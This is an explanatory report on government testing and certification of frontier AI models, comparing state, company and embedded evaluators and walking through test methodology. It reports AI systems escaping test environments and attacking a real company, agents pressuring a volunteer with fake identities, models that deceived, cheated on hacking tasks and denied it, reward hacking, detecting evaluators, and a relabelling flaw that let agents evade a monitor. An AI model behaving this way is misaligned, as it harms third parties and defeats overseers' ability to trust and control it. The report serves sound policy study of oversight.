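# Government testing and certification of AI models, and the prospect of a shared international effort

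## What does it mean for a government to test or certify an AI model?

In government testing of AI, a public body measures what an AI model can do, how easily people can misuse it, and how well its protections hold. Certification goes further in that an authorised body declares that the model met a stated standard, which may have legal consequences. Britain and the United States have had public bodies that test models since 2023, but neither country certifies them. China's regulators clear AI services before the public can use them, and the European Union has written formal checks into law for some kinds of AI system.

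One example is the US government's test of GLM-5.2, a large language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai put the model's weights online. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the file can run the model and, as Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* about a similar Chinese release, can also modify it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could therefore test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission. Its staff downloaded the weights, loaded them onto the office's own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the installation worked. CAISI published its findings in July as *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

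Some of the tests measured ability. One public set, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript inside the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had ranked its model's coding between two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The private test covers a narrower kind of task than "coding" in general, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Keeping a test private, or "held-out", prevents companies from training their models on its questions.

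CAISI also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent with access to simulated email, calendars and documents. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without the malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI added that people who host the weights themselves can remove the refusals, so its results give only a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

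CAISI produced information that other people could use or ignore. It did not give a pass or fail, and it had no power to order a change.

### Models, tests and safeguards

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Other definitions use spending or measured ability. GLM-5.2 is hard to classify under any of these definitions. CAISI judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released, but also that it was about as capable as an American model half a year older.

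An *evaluation* is a structured measurement of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. A *safeguard test* is an evaluation that checks whether the protections around a model stop harmful use. Measuring ability and testing safeguards require opposite set-ups. When CAISI measured the hacking ability of the American models for comparison, it used versions with their makers' external filters off, because a refusal would have hidden what the model could do. When it measured safeguards, it used the versions that ordinary customers get. A tester who confused the two could mistake a weak model for a well-protected one, or an effective filter for a lack of ability. Getting a model to show its full ability, through careful prompting, good tools or extra tuning, is called *elicitation* and takes skill.

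None of this yet amounts to certification. The vocabulary for that is older than AI and comes from ordinary products.

### From a standard to enforcement

Electric kettles illustrate how product testing and certification work. A committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission writes a standard that sets out, among other things, how much current may leak to the casing and what must happen when someone switches the kettle on empty. A national accreditation body sends assessors to a laboratory to examine its staff, instruments and methods. If these are good enough, the body grants *accreditation*, official recognition that the laboratory is competent to do this work. The laboratory then tests sample kettles. If they meet the standard, a certification body issues a *certificate*, a formal statement that this kettle met this standard at a given time. Inspectors with legal powers can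 remove a dangerous kettle from sale even if it has a certificate.

*Conformity assessment* is the general name for the procedure that shows a product meets stated requirements. European law lets makers of most household appliances do the checking and sign the declaration themselves, though many pay for an outside certificate because retailers like to see one. An aviation authority, by contrast, must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft may carry passengers, so here certification is tied to a *licence*, meaning legal permission without which an activity is forbidden. Certification and licensing often occur together, but some certificates are not legally required, and some licences, such as many fishing licences, involve no test.

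For frontier models, testing is the strongest part of this process. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, has measured models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. In the spring of 2026 it tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. This is a good measurement, but a laboratory testing a kettle could also say whether the product is acceptable, and UK AISI could not do that because there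 was no agreed requirement to compare the result with.

The standards now being developed are mostly about how to measure. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. It has also started work on standards for AI agents, as described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Such documents can make two laboratories' results comparable, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is too much, which is both a political and a technical decision.

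Accreditation barely exists for bodies that test AI models. The British and American institutes get their standing from the governments that created them, not from an outside assessor. Accredited certifiers do issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, and AI companies advertise them. These certificates cover how a company organises its work, but not whether a particular model can help somebody build a weapon.

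Neither Britain nor the United States certifies AI models themselves, and neither has much enforcement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American office's mandate is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers, run unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. Perhaps the nearest thing to a consequence is its agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI, since a company might lose a sale over a poor result. The EU has gone further, at least in law, because the AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. Of the four, only China has officials make a decision before launch, though this applies to services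 for the public and not to everything a laboratory builds.

### From Bletchley to the incidents of 2026

Government testing of frontier models dates from the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Around the summit, the British government launched its AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own, inside NIST. Both depended on the companies' cooperation. A year later, the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, held in San Francisco, and the British and American institutes began jointly testing models before release.

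In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its AI institute's name to signal a concern with crime and national security. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement. American state testing continued after the change, with CAISI evaluating a series of Chinese models and keeping up its work with the British. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported in November that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that CAISI has therefore become CAISSI.

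A run of accidents in the summer of 2026 changed the politics. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had broken out of their test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that some observers called it the first real-world case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about, and that many called it a "warning shot". By late August, models from at least three firms had been involved in similar incidents, and *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (Claims Journal, 2026) described laboratories and security companies rethinking how they test.

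One of the accidents happened at a government body, UK AISI, which noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. In its *Incident Report*, the institute insisted that no model had escaped, since the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full ability. That distinction is fair, and it makes the OpenAI case the more alarming failure of containment, but it does less to defend UK AISI's conduct as a tester. The institute conceded that it had been slow to reconsider whether open internet access was an acceptable risk,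 and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also cautioned that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it could not yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests and spent two months on repairs. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work.

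Until these incidents, the case for state testing had rested largely on forecasts of what people might do with a model after its release. The incidents occurred during testing, and some of the models were in configurations that no customer could buy. This strengthened the argument that governments should examine models earlier, while they are still inside the company. It also showed that a testing laboratory can itself be dangerous, so a government that orders more tests needs to be able to contain them.

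*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Calls for compulsory testing followed, and events in Britain soon gave its supporters an argument. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Two weeks later, Kelly's follow-up, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), cited reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

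The reports did not mean that all access had ceased. Three days after the second article, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests it had run before OpenAI released that model to the public. Still, a tester who works by invitation can lose the invitation, and may lose it for the model that most needs testing. Defenders of the voluntary arrangement reply that companies gave UK AISI versions of their models with the filters off because they trusted it, and that a legal duty to submit a model would not by itself produce that kind of help. A law would have to specify what access the tester gets, and the ministry would need people who know what to ask for.

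To do this well, a ministry therefore needs skill, secrecy and containment as much as legal powers. There is at least a small precedent for countries doing it together. Six days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, British and American government testers published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But these were two close allies testing a third country's product, so the study doesn't show whether either would let a foreign laboratory test its own companies' models or accept that laboratory's verdict.

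## How does testing by a state differ from testing that companies arrange themselves?

Most testing of frontier models happens inside the companies that build them. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves, and a small group of outside organisations that work for several developers ran much of the rest. Some of these organisations get money from the companies they help to evaluate.

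A company can arrange outside testing by hiring an evaluator, hosting one in its offices, or letting a government institute test its models under a voluntary agreement. These arrangements differ mainly in how much the tester can see.

### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester sends prompts through the ordinary interface, as a paying customer would. This is enough to test safeguards. For tests of ability, the developer can supply a version without safeguards, by switching off the model's filters or by training a variant that doesn't refuse.

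Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. A tester who can read it may find a statement that the model is being tested, or a plan to take a shortcut that the answer doesn't mention. Deeper access lets the tester inspect the numbers inside the model as it runs, or train it further to see what abilities emerge. A tester who has the weights can do all of this without asking the developer again, but the weights of a closed model are among its developer's most valuable secrets.

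Training records contain information that even the finished model's weights can't reveal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may later stop writing down such thoughts while continuing to act on them, so a tester who has only the final version could miss behaviour that was visible halfway through training.

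Giving testers more access also increases the damage if that access is stolen. An attacker with a tester's login might copy the weights or remove safety controls. RUSI (2026), the British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that maps types of access to their risks. In practice, evaluators more often complain of too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outsiders often get limited access, limited information and little time. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

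### Four arrangements

| | In-house team | Hired evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Government institute, by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The company | The evaluator, within the company's brief | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The institute, for models that the company offers |
| Time | Throughout training and use | Often short, just before launch | Three weeks and six days in two pilots; permanent under newer promises | A window before the company's launch date |
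| Access | Potentially everything | Usually the interface, sometimes a version without safeguards | Some internal systems, staff and records | Often a version without safeguards, plus briefings |
| Who publishes | The company | The company, and sometimes the evaluator | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | The institute |
| Who acts on a bad result | The company | The company | The company | The company |

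A company's own testers can intervene long before a product exists. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend and can block the model even from internal use. In August 2026, after testing its forthcoming Astra model in-house, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

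In-house tests can miss serious faults. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention an Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that pursued rewards in training at the expense of its intended task. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Some outside evaluators don't charge the company whose models they assess. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, argues that outside evaluators can confirm a company's findings, bring independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. Some evaluators produce new facts, for example by trying to break a filter, while others judge evidence that the company has collected. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that these jobs need different skills and that the literature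 on AI auditing too often treats them as the same.

METR, a Californian non-profit, assessed the company's own evidence when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what its reviewers saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This gave the reviewers far more information than they could have got by using a model through an interface, but they still depended on Anthropic's account of its own work.

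Readers of system cards often can't tell what an outside evaluator did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting as inconsistent, with many cards mentioning outside evaluators only in general terms and giving few details of their methods. The company being tested also sets its evaluators' working conditions, including some of the rules they follow. Anthropic did this, probably sensibly, after some of the incidents of summer 2026 took place in outside evaluators' test environments. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains.

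Embedding an evaluator inside the company is the newest arrangement. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe two trials. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get around the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting could give an agent's traffic a different label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

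In the other trial, at OpenAI in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another Californian non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned two days on site and stayed for six. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

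### The conditions for embedded evaluators

By mid-September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered an outside team permanent access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk staff. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such arrangements credible. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and several heads of evaluation organisations, who may expect to get some of the work.

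The signatories' first concern is independence. They say no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and control their own reports. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a motive to soften bad news. Companies should also bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say openly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Few organisations can judge biology, hacking and alignment equally well, and a single evaluator's mistakes might go unnoticed.

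The signatories want evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies could ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. That rule would not have allowed the broad right to redact that OpenAI had in the Hugging Face investigation. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board, so that managers can't filter what directors hear.

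Companies must not retaliate against evaluators, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that continues after an unflattering report. Without these protections, a careful evaluator might test less or soften its conclusions. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff. METR's three weeks at Anthropic support this, since a tester using the ordinary interface had little chance of finding the labelling flaw.

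These conditions are not yet binding. The signatories want them standardised and enforced, and they regard embedded evaluation as a complement to other outside scrutiny. Charnock, Williams and colleagues go further, recommending detailed public reports at least every quarter and the referral of serious unresolved problems to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. They concede that companies may be less willing to host evaluators who can report them to the government. The strictest conditions are therefore the hardest to obtain as long as hosting is voluntary.

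### Government testers as guests

UK AISI works under voluntary agreements, so it too has to ask companies for what it needs. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute said it needs regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best, details of the planned safeguards, and the company's own test results for comparison. It also wants enough time to check its work and report back before the model's release.

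Government testing can be useful when a company cooperates. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response. Anthropic reported the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way to disguise harmful exchanges from its filters. These are the companies' own accounts, and they concern protections that a company can improve without cancelling a launch. They don't show what would happen if UK AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

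A government's access to a model can also depend on another government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies." Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that, the day news broke that it had withheld Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised an outside evaluator "wide-ranging access", which would give a private organisation a closer look at the company than an allied government had.

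Britain regained its access in October. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that UK AISI could test the latest models. But Narayan also said that a country that relies on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What only a state can add

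A private evaluator gets access through a contract, which the company can decline to sign. A state can pass a law that obliges the company to hand over a model or its records, as the EU has done for general-purpose models. A letter from a single legislator creates no such obligation, so the company can choose how to answer. On 10 August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about its hacking incidents and asked for the logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them or said how often in the past year one of its internal models had acted outside its authorised container.

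States also have secret knowledge of threats. A tester who asks a model about nuclear weapon design needs to know whether the answer is right, and the people who know are mostly forbidden to tell a private tester. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration partly for this reason. Much the same is true of intelligence about which hostile groups are trying to use AI and where they get stuck. Not every government tester has this knowledge itself. CAISI's mandate, for example, covers unclassified tests, so it would need other agencies for classified ones.

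A state can also restrict a model's release. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. No private evaluator could have made that decision, whatever part test results played in it. A state may use this power badly, and the British testers were among the foreigners with reason to worry about it.

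A government institute can have one of these advantages without the others. UK AISI can draw on Britain's security services, but it has no advantage over a hired evaluator on the measure in the last row of the table.

### How companies respond to findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to measure how much outside findings matter. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

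The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings. Each came from an actual test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could be a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

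The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They could document that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in one case.

The 86% of serious warnings counted as having no response may include faults that a company repaired quietly, or repaired publicly without crediting the evaluator, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignored that many. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, because a detailed account of a repaired filter may help the next attacker. The figure also combines government institutes with private and academic testers, so we can't use it to judge whether companies take a state's findings more seriously. Casper, who signed the open letter and co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, is not a neutral party.

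Even so, customers and legislators have to rely on the same public record as the researchers, and for most of the significant risks they cannot tell from it whether anybody fixed the problem. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. A state could require these procedures without running any tests itself.

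### The case for voluntary testing

Companies can act faster than regulators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August under new requirements. A regulator would have needed a legal basis, evidence and probably a hearing to order such a pause, and might have lacked staff who understood which runs to stop.

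The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these models, and those people may speak more freely to an invited tester they trust than to an inspector who can fine their employer. Lawyers similarly worry that companies may write fewer candid documents if those documents could end up in court. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

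OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the best evidence for the voluntary approach. The company had planned to release the flagship model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, although no law required it to cancel. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

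Critics reply that OpenAI decided alone. It chose the tests, set the threshold and judged the result, and it confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. If the company had lowered the threshold a little and released the model, outsiders might never have known. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of the British and American institutes, but those institutes don't make the release decisions.

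Defenders of voluntary testing argue that companies have strong reasons of their own to be careful. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and customers are unlikely to pay for an agent that deceives them. Defenders can also point out that governments are not always more open than companies. The Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, although organisations on the left and right have asked it to.

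That is a reasonable answer for harms whose consequences fall on the company. It works less well for harms to strangers, such as the victims of an attack that a customer carries out with the model, because the company bears only some of the consequences. It also depends on competitors being equally careful. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month. A company that was behind its rivals and short of money would find the same decision much harder, and under a voluntary system nobody outside the company could make that decision for it.

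## How does a government laboratory test a model, step by step?

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

To produce a result like this, a laboratory must first decide which harm it is worried about and design tasks that test for it. It measures how well people do on the tasks, gets the best performance it can from the model, and runs each task several times. Then it grades the attempts, works out how uncertain the score is, and reports to someone who can act on the findings.

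### From a harm to a task

The claim that "AI will help hackers" is too vague to test, so a tester has to specify who would do what with the model's help. For example, a criminal without specialist training would use it to break into a company's network. The tester can then choose what to measure, such as whether the model can find a weakness in a program or move from one compromised computer to the next.

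The tester also needs to know what the result is for. INESIA, the French government's AI evaluation institute, advises testers with limited time to ask which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. It recommends starting with a quick test to see whether a longer one is worth the effort. The network of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, takes a similar approach in its first best-practice guide, which covers the objective and the choice of test before any technical settings. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes both documents.

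The method depends on which harm the laboratory is testing for. A set of questions tests a model's knowledge, and software can grade the answers quickly. An agent task, in which the model uses tools to solve a practical problem, is closer to what a hacker does. A trial with human participants takes much longer, but it directly measures how much the model helps a person.

### Question sets and human baselines

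For chemistry and biology, AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, covering experiment design, laboratory technique and the output of scientific software. AISI also gave the questions to people with PhDs or similar professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These scores are the *human baseline*. Without them, an official might think a model that answered half the chemistry questions correctly was mediocre, although it had done slightly better than the experts.

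The newest American question set is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI and published in October 2026. It contains 600 questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help a legitimate chemist or a dangerous one. For instance, a question might concern a method that works equally well for a useful material and a harmful one. Older chemistry tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested generally got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

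The researchers also looked at whether models recognised dangerous questions and how they responded to them. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model flagged a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find that pattern. A tester who checked only whether a model could recognise danger would therefore overrate its protections.

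Scale hopes to measure uplift, meaning how much a novice gains from using a model, but DualChem's accuracy scores are less informative about this because the questions test the model alone. A correct answer may be useless to someone who can't carry out the procedure, and a partly wrong answer may still save that person weeks of reading.

### The case for held-out tests

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. A model can learn the questions, or their style, without gaining the skill they are supposed to measure. Scale sells testing services and would profit if governments agreed. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did worse on a private software test than its maker's ranking implied, which gives the argument some support. NIST has since built a platform around unpublished data. In July 2026, *NIST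 unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to check. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in the questions, and a company with a poor score can't easily contest it. The questions may not stay secret either, since a tester who sends them to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer access to them. Agreements can forbid the developer from keeping or using them, but the tester then has to trust the company or check that it complies.

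The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators publish their aims and methods but hold back sensitive material, such as hacking datasets, questions about weapons, and ways around a model's protections. If laboratories publish enough about their methods, other experts can at least judge whether a secret test was sensible. NIST has drafted guidance on evaluation methods, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

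### Agent tasks in a closed environment

Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a network of computers that imitates a possible target. In many ranges, the tester hides short pieces of text, called flags, at points along an attack, and an agent that returns a flag proves it reached that point. The tester usually also plants the weaknesses that make the attack possible. AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on a series of harder ranges. In Zero Energy, AISI used stronger security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker.

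A network without a planted route is more realistic, but failures are harder to interpret because the testers can't be sure that any attack would work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If AISI had tested only that model, it could not have said whether the model was weak or the network was secure. The two newer models succeeded on the same network, which showed that an attack could work and is good evidence of a large gain in ability.

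This result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, the simulation had no security team watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

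The environment also has to isolate the agent from the outside world, so testers run it in a *sandbox*, a set of computers or programs with limited connections. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in one of the institute's sandboxes, had identified the institute by name despite the countermeasures in place. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. An agent that can do this may also realise that it is being tested.

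AISI also checked its defences by writing a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March and using frontier models to look for faulty settings on its research platform in July. Neither check prevented the accident it discovered later that month, because AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. An agent without internet access is safer to test, but it may perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands. AISI has since redesigned some of its tests.

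Much of the software is public. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a program that gives a model its task and tools, records what it does and organises the grading. A set of sandboxing tools followed in 2025. On 18 June 2026, with its Engineering Playbook, the institute opened up parts of the wider research system it runs its evaluations on. Another laboratory can use these instead of building everything itself, though it would still need its own secret tasks.

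### Getting the model's full ability

Elicitation depends partly on the software around a model, which testers call its *scaffold*. The scaffold lets the model run programs, keep track of a long task, or divide the work into parts. AISI's staff once spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for hacking tasks. They rewrote the instructions, improved the tool for typing commands and changed how the agent handled longer jobs. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a success rate of 25%, the improved agent needed only about 13% of the text that an unoptimised one used. The staff ran these experiments on a separate set of development tasks, which is good practice because tuning an agent on the final test inflates its score.

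An agent's score also depends on how much computing time it may use. Evaluators usually limit this for each task, partly to save money. When AISI raised the limits in 2026, its estimates changed of how capable models were, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the most advanced models were improving. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limit, and two laboratories that want to compare results have to agree on one.

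AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate models' full abilities. It often can't train a model further, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build a custom scaffold. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Completing an attack without cheating shows that a model can do so under those conditions, but a model may fail because the testers haven't found the right approach.

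### Running and grading

Language models don't respond identically every time, so AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. Software can grade a flag or a short answer automatically, but laboratory instructions need judgement. AISI uses language models to score biology protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. The institute then checked whether a selection of the protocols worked in a real laboratory. This is slow and expensive, but without it the grading models might give high scores to text that only looks scientific.

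A correct final answer can also mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Such cases are hard to grade because an agent that gets the flag through a flaw in the testing software has broken the rules but has also shown some hacking skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure.

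To find out how an agent got its answer, reviewers read the *transcript*, the record of its messages and tool use. An expert can take many hours to reconstruct a long run. Other language models can sort and summarise transcripts, but they make mistakes too. AISI's *Transect* (2026), a free tool for reviewing transcripts, therefore lets a reviewer check each automated judgement against the passages behind it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, so transcripts may become less useful.

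### How certain is a score?

Suppose that a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks, or 60%. The 50 tasks are only a sample of those that the laboratory could have written, and with a different 50 the model might have solved 27 or 34. A *95% interval* expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would include the model's true success rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. For a success rate p on n tasks, the simplest formula is:

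p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

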